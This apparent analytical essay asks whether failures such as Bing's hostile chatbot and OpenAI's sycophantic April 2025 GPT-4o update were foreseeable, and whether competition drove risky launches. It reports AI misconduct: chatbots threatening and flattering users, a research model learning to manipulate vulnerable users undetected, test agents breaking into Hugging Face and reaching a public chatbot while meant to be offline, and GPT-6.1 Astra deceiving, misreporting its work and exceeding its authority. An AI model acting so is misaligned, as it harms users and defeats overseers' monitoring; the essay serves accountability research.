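After the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported another warning. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, OpenAI cautioned Microsoft early in 2023 against adding GPT-4 to Bing without further training. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* adds that OpenAI expected an inadequately trained version to give users strange responses. Microsoft declined to comment on what it called rumours and speculation.

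OpenAI had built the model, so it was well placed to judge it. More training is also a specific remedy, though it could have meant missing the launch date. If OpenAI gave its warning between the start of 2023 and the launch, Microsoft had at most about five weeks to act on it.

The warning, as publicly described, was vague, though. "Strange responses" could mean false answers, nonsense or threats, and it is not unusual for a supplier to advise more time before a launch. The story also emerged after the failure, and it made OpenAI look more prudent than its partner, Microsoft. A dated email with examples attached would be much stronger evidence. Without one, the report is better evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry than that it knew what Sydney would do.

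### Grading the Bing case

This kind of failure was foreseeable. Gupta's post described it on a Microsoft-run forum 76 days before the launch, after a trial that Microsoft had organised. The post shows that Microsoft didn't have to release the chatbot more widely to discover the problem. It doesn't refute Scott in the narrow sense, because he could answer that a trial in India is not a lab.

Laboratory tests might also have found the chatbot's hostility. Ten testers could have held eight long, quarrelsome conversations each, for a total of 80. If the chatbot turned hostile in one of every 20, the testers would have had a 98 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Nobody has published the real rate, and quarrelling with a chatbot for two hours is an easier test to think of now that Roose has shown what can happen. Still, testers could have done it with methods available in 2022.

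The evidence does not yet prove that Microsoft foresaw the failure. The forum post came from a user outside the company, and the published accounts of OpenAI's warning are too vague to prove it. Kokotajlo's account would be enough if records confirmed it, because the board he says received the reports was partly Microsoft's.

It is harder to judge whether Microsoft could have foreseen how common hostile replies would be. If the Indian trial used GPT-4, Microsoft could have made a useful estimate by counting the hostile replies in the transcripts. If the trial used only older models, Microsoft would have needed a new one, perhaps with a few thousand users for a few weeks.

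Some details of the failure may have depended on a public release. The chatbot could search the web, and it threatened one user after finding what he had posted about it. In a private trial, there would have been much less for it to find. But the chatbot's hostility had already appeared in India, so the public release would account only for the circumstances in which it reappeared.

Microsoft also had an easy remedy. After the bad publicity, it limited conversations to five turns, which made the hostile behaviour much harder to trigger. The limit annoyed many users, and the company soon began to relax it. But Microsoft could have launched with short conversations and lengthened them as it learned how the chatbot behaved, which would have been far easier than retraining the model or delaying the release.

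### A lawsuit against xAI and emails at OpenAI

Lawsuits also make internal warnings public. Devin Kim's 2026 case against xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is one example, though no court has upheld its allegations. One side's lawyers write a complaint after the events and choose which messages to quote, so any account in it of internal warnings is weak evidence on its own. The evidence would be stronger if Kim produced the original messages, with dates and recipients, and if they described a particular fault. xAI's replies would matter just as much, but the public might never see them if the case were settled early.

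The New York Times reported in 2026 that some OpenAI employees had questioned in emails how the company was monitoring models under test. In July 2026, after those emails, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened during testing, so it was not a post-release failure and is not evidence for or against the claim that only release can reveal such problems. But it is relevant to how to weigh warnings, because the employees had raised doubts about the safeguard meant to catch misbehaviour in tests.

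The emails are useful evidence because employees wrote them before the break-in, but how much they prove about it depends on how specific they are. If an employee wrote that nobody would notice agents reaching outside systems, that employee had identified the danger, and OpenAI could have checked by staging a harmless escape and seeing whether the monitors raised an alarm. A general complaint that monitoring was inadequate would be weaker evidence, particularly if staff made similar complaints about many tests that ended without incident. OpenAI would still have had good reason to run the same check, because the monitors protect every test and one exercise is a small burden compared with a break-in at another company.

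## Was the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 foreseeable?

OpenAI and the New York Times have each published a detailed account of how OpenAI tested and approved its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The accounts agree on most events but differ on whether staff identified the update's sycophancy before launch.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT had become absurdly flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the New York Times that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Some replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth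 so clearly and powerfully."

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to quickly reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### How the update came to favour flattery

The weight OpenAI gives each reward signal in reinforcement learning affects what a model learns. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

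An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.4 on the ratings signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer scores higher and training makes frankness more likely. If the ratings signal gets 30 percent of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.61 overall and the flattering one 0.66, so training makes flattery more likely. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the ratings signal gets more than 20 percent of the weight.

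In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that GPT-4o then learned to exploit that model's weaknesses. He also quotes another researcher, John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, which is how thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT work.

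The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and it found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. A hacker who claimed to have extracted that prompt said it included an instruction to match the user's "vibe" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

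OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have been what made the model sycophantic. That would explain why tests of the separate changes found no problem. It does less to excuse the launch, because OpenAI normally combines the changes into one model and evaluates that model before release.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, and the trial measured the same thing. It would probably have gone well whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was sound. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

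### Two accounts of the testing

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful, which OpenAI tried on some users. The favourite was known internally as HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave it the hands-on testing that OpenAI calls a "vibe check".

| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
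|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally looked good, including tests of behaviour | HH was among the versions with the highest intelligence and safety scores |
| User trial | Users seemed to like the model | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees |
| Expert testers | Some felt the model was slightly off, and some were more concerned about tone and style | A member of Model Behavior said the team found that HH felt off |
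| Sycophancy | Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", but nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing | Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss the problem, according to three employees |
| Decision | OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users | Performance metrics won out over the vibe check |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users in over-the-top language, and that it set up the channel to discuss "this problem of sycophancy". If staff discussed HH's sycophancy there before the launch, OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged it is misleading at best.

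Both accounts could still be literally true. The testers might have discussed sycophancy on Slack but written only "tone" in their formal feedback. Or the channel might have covered GPT-4o in general, which would fit OpenAI's admission that staff had talked about the risk for some time. Alternatively, someone may have created the channel after the public complaints began, and employees later remembered it as earlier. People tend to place their insights too early, and these employees were speaking after the failure.

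The channel's creation date and first messages would probably settle the matter. A message from before 24 April saying that HH flattered its users would prove that someone at OpenAI had foreseen the failure. If the channel dates from that weekend, OpenAI's account stands. The membership list would show whether the people who approved the launch could read the discussion, and the record of their decision would show how they judged it. Georgetown Law has asked who authorised the release and what internal reports of sycophancy existed, but OpenAI has not published the documents that would answer this.

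For now, it seems more likely than not that someone had connected HH with sycophancy before the launch. Three employees described the channel, and OpenAI says the topic was already under discussion. It is much less certain how clearly anyone raised the concern with the people in charge.

Retellings make the warning sound stronger than the original reporting does. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that the Model Behavior team "warned against the release". Hill and Valentino-DeVries say only that the team thought HH felt off and opened a channel to discuss it. They don't say that the team advised managers against launching the model.

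Lambert has some sympathy for the managers. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them looked good. He writes that models often feel odd and that it can be hard to pin down what is wrong with them. Testers may therefore have a vague feeling that something is off before many harmless launches. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so it could support this defence by publishing what its testers said about the others.

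Zvi replies in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that managers who don't know why a model feels off should find out before they launch it. He would let expert testers block a release until someone changes their minds. Asking the testers which conversations had bothered them would have taken OpenAI little effort. OpenAI has since conceded that launching was the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

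### What researchers already knew

By April 2025, researchers had been writing about sycophantic AI for more than three years. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) compared training a powerful model to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. The child can judge candidates only by how they behave, and may hire a sycophant who does whatever makes the child happy in the short term. A model trained on human approval could similarly learn to pursue approval itself, even when people approve of the wrong things.

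This is close to the cause OpenAI later identified. But Cotra was writing about much more powerful systems, such as an AI financial adviser that puts its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look good. She also said that people disagreed widely about how likely such outcomes were. Her essay gave developers a reason to look for sycophancy but didn't provide a way to test for it.

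Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's researchers generated the questions automatically and found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. The questions are public, so OpenAI could have used them or written similar ones.

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), all but the smallest models rejected false sums almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answers people prefer. A developer who rewards a model for answers that people prefer should therefore expect to reward some agreement for its own sake.

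The closest precedent appeared five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some of these users wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and rewarded the model for supporting them. The model had been safety-trained and gave these users sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the harmful behavior.

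The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated users vulnerable in this way. The model learned to recognise those users from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with everyone else. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The experiment used artificial users, and the clues about which ones were vulnerable were fairly blunt. For instance, the researchers had another AI model write backgrounds implying that vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. So the results can't show how often a real product would harm people. But they did show that training on user ratings, which OpenAI was about to do, could make a model sycophantic and could harm a small minority of users while most noticed nothing.

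### Would a sycophancy test have caught it?

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler asks what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. The answer depends on the test, because a test for one sycophantic behaviour could miss another. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models already deferred to claims in a prompt before any fine-tuning, but the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objected mostly appeared after later training.

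Neither behaviour is quite the same as lavishly praising a bad idea, the most obvious fault in April. Tests that directly measure excessive validation, such as ELEPHANT, are newer. So OpenAI might have run Anthropic's 2022 questions, seen little change and launched anyway.

OpenAI could have drawn a better test from its own rules. On 12 February 2025, about ten weeks before the update, it published a new version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The new version, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". When users ask for criticism of their work, the model should act as a firm sounding board rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI also released early results on how well its models followed the Spec, so it was already measuring compliance with at least some of these rules.

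A tester could have turned that passage into an experiment by giving 200 poor business plans to both the current GPT-4o and the new version and counting how often each praised them. If the current version praised 20 plans and the new one 100, the problem would have been obvious without statistics. This would have taken a day or two with tools OpenAI already had. The true difference is unknown, but it was apparently large enough for staff to sense it in conversation.

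OpenAI already had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, though they were not part of its launch process, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy evaluations was under way. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for sycophancy and other faults in early summer 2025. That this happened so soon after the April update suggests that OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before launch but had not made it a priority.

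### The Replika debate of 2020 and 2021

OpenAI had also seen how emotionally vulnerable people used its technology long before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 it supplied its language model to Replika, an app that lets people create AI friends. Many users fell in love with them, according to Replika's former head of AI. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal feelings.

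Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees then argued in memos and on Slack about AI companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

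Krueger later told the New York Times that training chatbots to engage people and keep them coming back had presented risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

She said this after the harm had occurred, so hindsight may have sharpened her memory. But she had run tests at the time, and the memos and Slack messages should show what she and her colleagues predicted. If they warned that companion chatbots could endanger people in a mental health crisis, her claim is correct about that kind of harm, but that would not mean anyone in 2020 foresaw a flattering update to a different model five years later.

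The debate also undermines part of OpenAI's explanation. In May 2025, the company said that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, "something we didn’t see as much even a year ago". That may be true of ChatGPT's traffic, but OpenAI had watched Replika's users do the same in 2020, and its GPT-4o system card had discussed emotional reliance in 2024. The 2021 ban dealt with sexual content and did little to address dependence.

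### Grading the flattery

This kind of flattery was foreseeable. Researchers had described its cause and published tests for it, and OpenAI's own rules prohibited it. The company had also discussed sycophancy as a risk in GPT-4o before the launch. Whether anyone foresaw HH's failure in particular depends on what people wrote in the Slack channel.

The best argument on OpenAI's side is that every chatbot is somewhat sycophantic, and nobody could infer from this general tendency that this update would be much worse. That partly answers critics who cite only Cotra's essay or the 2022 test. It works less well against critics who point out that OpenAI was, by its own account, adding user ratings to the reward for this update. A developer that changes the reward in a way known to encourage flattery has a specific reason to measure flattery before and after the change.

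### Grading its extent

OpenAI could probably have estimated how common the flattery was, because it had already given HH to a small group of real users, whose conversations included their own questions, habits and stored memories. Suppose 1 in 20 of those conversations contained gross flattery. A reviewer, or an automated grader working from fixed instructions, would have found about 50 cases in a sample of 1,000, with a likely range of 36 to 64. That estimate would have been accurate enough to predict tens of millions of cases in a billion conversations.

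Nobody has published how often the update produced sycophantic replies. With 500 million weekly users, even a rare fault would produce many screenshots, so public complaints alone don't prove that it was common. But a few expert testers had sensed something wrong during ordinary conversations, and Goldman noticed the inflated praise while asking for feedback on an outline. Both would be unlikely if the behaviour were rare.

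The strength of the public reaction was harder to predict. Users in the trial liked HH, but the most vocal users hated it after the release. People who rate one pleasing answer at a time may not notice a pattern until others post similar answers online and make fun of them. If that explains the difference, the general release taught OpenAI something about its public image that a private trial could not. OpenAI could still have found out how often the model flattered people before the general release.

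### Grading the severe harm

The update cannot account for all the mental health crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found among ChatGPT users. HH was available for only a few days, while the nearly 50 cases occurred over a much longer period. One of the people who died had begun discussing suicide with the chatbot in March. A fair verdict has to cover all the versions of GPT-4o in use during the spring of 2025, of which HH was the most sycophantic.

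This kind of harm was foreseeable, and some people at OpenAI had probably foreseen it. Krueger had tested how the company's technology responded to people in crisis, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown that training on ratings could lead a model to encourage vulnerable users' worst impulses. In March 2025, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said they had put the issue "on our radar".

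The emails were a better warning than most because they reached the right people about a month before HH. But the writers were delighted with ChatGPT, and a reader who had never heard of chatbot-related delusions could have taken many of the messages for eccentric fan mail. Kwon called it behaviour that the company had not seen before. Even so, managers who had just asked staff to investigate such conversations had good reason to check whether the next update would produce more of them.

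The extent of the severe harm was much harder to foresee. Studies suggest that between 5 and 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about a seventieth of the lower figure. Someone relying on psychiatric research alone could have predicted that millions of ChatGPT's users were vulnerable, but not how many would show signs of a crisis.

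OpenAI could have narrowed this range by searching existing conversations for signs of distress, as it did later. Measuring the added effect of a single update would have been harder. If HH had raised the share of users with such signs from 0.07 to 0.10 percent, a trial would have needed about 150,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. OpenAI could have run such a trial, since that is only 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. But signs of distress are not the same as harm caused by the chatbot, and a trial that large would have exposed many vulnerable people to the model. The more practical precaution was to test the model on simulated conversations with people in crisis and fix what it got wrong, without first estimating how many real people it would affect.

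### The version that OpenAI restored

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from late March known internally as GG. Around the same time, Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG was one of those updates. On 2 May, OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced responses". That was presumably true compared with HH, but OpenAI didn't mention that Altman had criticised GG as well.

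OpenAI chose GG because it needed to act fast, had about a month of experience with that version, and would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. These were reasonable grounds for an emergency measure lasting a few days or weeks. But from the end of April at the latest, OpenAI foresaw the risk of continued flattery and accepted it in exchange for a more capable model while it worked on fixes.

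The company faced a similar choice in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating model. Many users were upset, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It did not retire the model until 13 February 2026. By then, officials had said in internal meetings that its potential for harm was hard to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*.

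Some users had pleaded to keep GPT-4o, including a man who said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Their attachment is a serious argument for keeping it available, at least to adults who chose it, but only on the grounds that the benefits justified a known danger. By the time OpenAI offered the model again, it had seen what GPT-4o could do to vulnerable people, so it could no longer defend that decision by saying that only real use would reveal the risk.

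## Did competitive pressure cause known risks to be shipped?

Critics often blame launches like these on the race between AI companies. That claim needs more evidence than the claim that the failure was foreseeable, because it is about why the company launched. Even without rivals, a company might ship a known fault to please its investors. Strong competition also doesn't show that a company knew about a fault, since its staff might not have noticed it.

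### What a critic has to prove

To show that competition made a company ship a known risk, a critic has to establish that:

1. people in the company knew about the risk before the launch;
2. the company chose the launch date in response to a rival; and
3. without the rival, it would have waited and used the time to fix the fault.

Suppose the pharmacy chain plans to launch its chatbot on 1 July, but moves the launch to 25 May after a competitor announces a similar bot for 1 June. The pharmacist's ticket about double doses proves that someone knew about the risk, and emails about the new date prove that the chain was responding to its competitor. But if the managers had already marked the ticket "fix after launch", the chain would have shipped the same fault in July. Competition would then have brought the harm forward by five weeks, but it wouldn't have caused the chain to ship the fault.

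Tickets, test reports and messages from before the launch can show what people knew. To link the launch date to a rival, a critic also needs the earlier launch plan and a message explaining why it changed. A launch just before a competitor's event is only suggestive, because the company might have finished its tests and then chosen that day for publicity.

The hardest part to establish is what the company would have done without the rival. The best evidence would be a repair that managers had scheduled and then dropped when they moved up the launch date. OpenAI reportedly advised Microsoft to train GPT-4 further before adding it to Bing, which helps show what Microsoft could have done with more time. A reviewer can also look at how the company handled similar faults when no rival was about to launch.

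A case can be weak overall even if each step looks strong. If a reviewer is 70 percent confident in the first of three steps, and equally confident in each later step given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is only about 34 percent.

Competition can also lead a company to ship a risk it doesn't know about, because a team in a hurry may never build the test that would have revealed the fault. To prove this happened, a critic would need evidence that staff asked for time to build the test and that managers refused because of a rival.

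### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, because the company's leaders had set a May launch date. According to the article, the testers did the work in one week, despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

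A member of the team responsible for the tests agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough time for them. The team had started rehearsing a few weeks before the launch. In April, he and company leaders had also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She also promised more time for testing in future.

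Outside red teamers also kept testing for about six weeks after the launch, but much of their testing covered voice features that OpenAI had not yet released.

The Washington Post's article is good evidence that OpenAI rushed, since a company representative confirmed the main facts against the company's interest. It is weak evidence that OpenAI shipped a known risk. The testers expected GPT-4o to pass, and the article does not report that it failed any test. The tests also did not cover flattery or emotional reliance, the faults for which the model later became notorious.

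The link to Google is weaker still. Google's conference could explain why OpenAI chose that particular Monday, but the article gives no reason for launching in May. William Saunders, an engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, but such dates don't necessarily result from competition. The fallback plan suggests that leaders were determined to launch in May, but also that a bad test result could have changed which version the public received.

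### From months of testing to days

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this "reckless". City AM links the cut to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI.

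OpenAI offered a different explanation a few days later. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for managing the most severe risks, states that new methods let the company improve its models more often and sometimes with less training. The company therefore needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional "deep dives" by experts to check them.

OpenAI's explanation is a reasonable defence of shorter tests. A computer can run thousands of test conversations overnight, and a small update may not need the months of work a new model does. But automated tests measure only what somebody designed them to measure. The explanation also doesn't cover why OpenAI chose to release models more often once it could, and competition is one obvious reason.

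OpenAI launched HH about two weeks after the Financial Times report. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have prevented HH's failure, because none of them measured sycophancy. The shorter schedule is therefore relevant to HH only if it left staff no time to build a test for sycophancy, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

### A rule for responding to rivals

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model with a "High" capability, meaning one that significantly increases an existing danger, until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. But OpenAI may adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or "Critical" capability without comparable protection.

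OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to shifts in the industry.

The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards achieve less when people can easily avoid them. If a rival's unprotected model already gives would-be attackers all the help they want, strict limits on OpenAI's model would stop few attacks but still hinder biologists and security researchers.

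The main objection is that the clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful competitor. On a ten-point scale of protection, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4 because a rival had released a model at 3. If five developers followed the same rule, one reckless release could lead all of them to relax their standards. Each might correctly judge that its own change was too small to matter, even though the five changes together increased the risk considerably. OpenAI says it included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but that condition only prevents OpenAI from becoming the least protective developer.

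The clause proves that OpenAI had considered weakening its safeguards because of a rival, but not that it ever did so. If OpenAI follows its own rule, any use of the clause will produce a dated public statement, which would be unusually good evidence for the second step of the causal test. OpenAI did the opposite when it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards and limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

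The clause also cannot explain the failures of Bing or HH. Bing's failure came two years before the clause existed, and HH's was outside its scope, which is limited to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### "Code Orange"

The most direct evidence of competitive pressure is an October 2025 message to all OpenAI employees in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange." Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described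 the message.

Turley sent it six months after HH, so it cannot show why OpenAI launched that update. It is better evidence about decisions from that autumn, when the company knew much more about the dangers of a chatbot that flatters people. In mid-October, Altman announced that ChatGPT could again act more like a friend, that customers could choose its personality, and that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it.

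OpenAI's defence is that it had made the product safer first. Altman said it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and an update that month helped the model recognise users in distress. The company says its aim is "healthy engagement" and treats people returning to ChatGPT as a sign that it is useful.

To show that competition caused a particular harm, a critic would need to identify a feature OpenAI released to meet the 5 percent goal, a danger staff had raised about it, and a safeguard the company left out to save time. None of these appears in the message, but it does show that senior managers discussed the safer model's weaker appeal together with the threat from rivals, which gives investigators good reason to look for such a feature.

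### Other reasons for a risky launch

The same launch can have several explanations, and some of them would apply even if a company had no rivals.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Likely result without rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | A date moved because of a rival and a repair put off | A later launch with the fault fixed |
| A misleading measurement | Managers citing good scores as their reason | The same launch |
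| A missing test | No measurement of the fault | The same launch, unless the race left no time to build the test |
| A considered judgement | A written comparison of harms and benefits | The same launch, unless the main benefit was beating a rival |

A misleading measurement and a missing test best explain the published evidence about HH. In their accounts, neither OpenAI nor the New York Times attributes the launch date to a rival.

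Competition may still have influenced what OpenAI measured. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success. But Turley had begun tracking such figures in early 2023, and OpenAI would have needed loyal customers to justify its valuation to investors even if it had dominated the market.

OpenAI's release of the Atlas browser looks more like a considered judgement, since the company warned users on launch day that its safeguards would not stop every attack. Competition could still have been part of that judgement. Outsiders would have to read the launch documents to find out whether managers considered only the benefits to users or also the risk of losing, say, a million customers to a rival during a month's delay.

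### Launches that companies held back

Companies in a close race do sometimes hold back a model because of test results, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authority. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have attracted plenty of attention.

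Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back a new model that was less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. The company had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions, and Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

The tests may not have been the only reason OpenAI held the model back. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. On 20 September, another agent reached a public chatbot during training, although it was supposed to be offline, and OpenAI then paused some work with its most capable models. After these incidents, releasing a model with known problems of this kind would have been unusually embarrassing. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to offer customers, so the hold hurt it less than it would have hurt a company with no other product.

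Even so, GPT-6.1 is a useful comparison with HH because OpenAI faced strong competitors both times. The main objection to HH was testers' feeling that something was off, while for GPT-6.1 OpenAI had measured a decline on safety evaluations. This suggests that a test result is more likely than an unmeasured misgiving to stop a launch, but two cases cannot prove it, particularly since OpenAI had changed its launch rules after HH.

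OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That was roughly two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1's planned October launch. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

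Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with the older GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have been much better in this respect than the shelved model. But a critic who argues that waiting would have let a company fix a fault should allow that the fix might have been only partial.

Meta also says it put safety ahead of speed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in September 2026 that the company had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post, and Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies Muse as Meta's personal AI agent. His statement is weaker evidence than OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6.1 because he gave no test results or original launch date, and he was arguing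 that each company could set a safe pace for itself. Meta's original schedule and a list of the faults it fixed would help confirm his claim.

He argues more broadly that competition encourages care. People will not want agents that ignore their instructions, he writes, and companies face significant liability for harm, so a developer that neglects alignment will fall behind. This is plausible for faults that customers notice and dislike, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. The argument is weak for flattery, since users in OpenAI's trial preferred HH. Competition also gives little protection to people who are not customers, such as someone whose private email an agent exposes, unless the courts make the company pay.

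These cases show that test results can stop a release, but not how often they do. Companies have more reason to publicise launches they held back for safety than to announce that they released a model despite a bad result.

### The costs of delay

Delaying a launch can cause harm as well as prevent it. GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o did and pushed back against delusional thinking, so delaying GPT-5 by three months would have left people in crisis with the more dangerous model for longer. A reviewer who faults a company for launching too early has to count the harm a delay would have caused.

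*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, argues more generally that delaying the release of advanced AI carries its own risks. A company that withholds a model from the public often keeps using it internally, including to develop the next one, so its private systems move further ahead of anything outsiders can examine. If the company improves its models by one step a month, the public sees a one-step change with monthly releases and a six-step change after a six-month hold. People have less warning of what is coming, and a small group controls the most capable systems in the meantime.

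The essay is mainly about the risk that an AI with harmful goals, or one serving a few people, could take power. In that scenario, the crucial moment is when a company lets such a system take over its AI research, long before any public launch. A safety check done only before public release may therefore come too late. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

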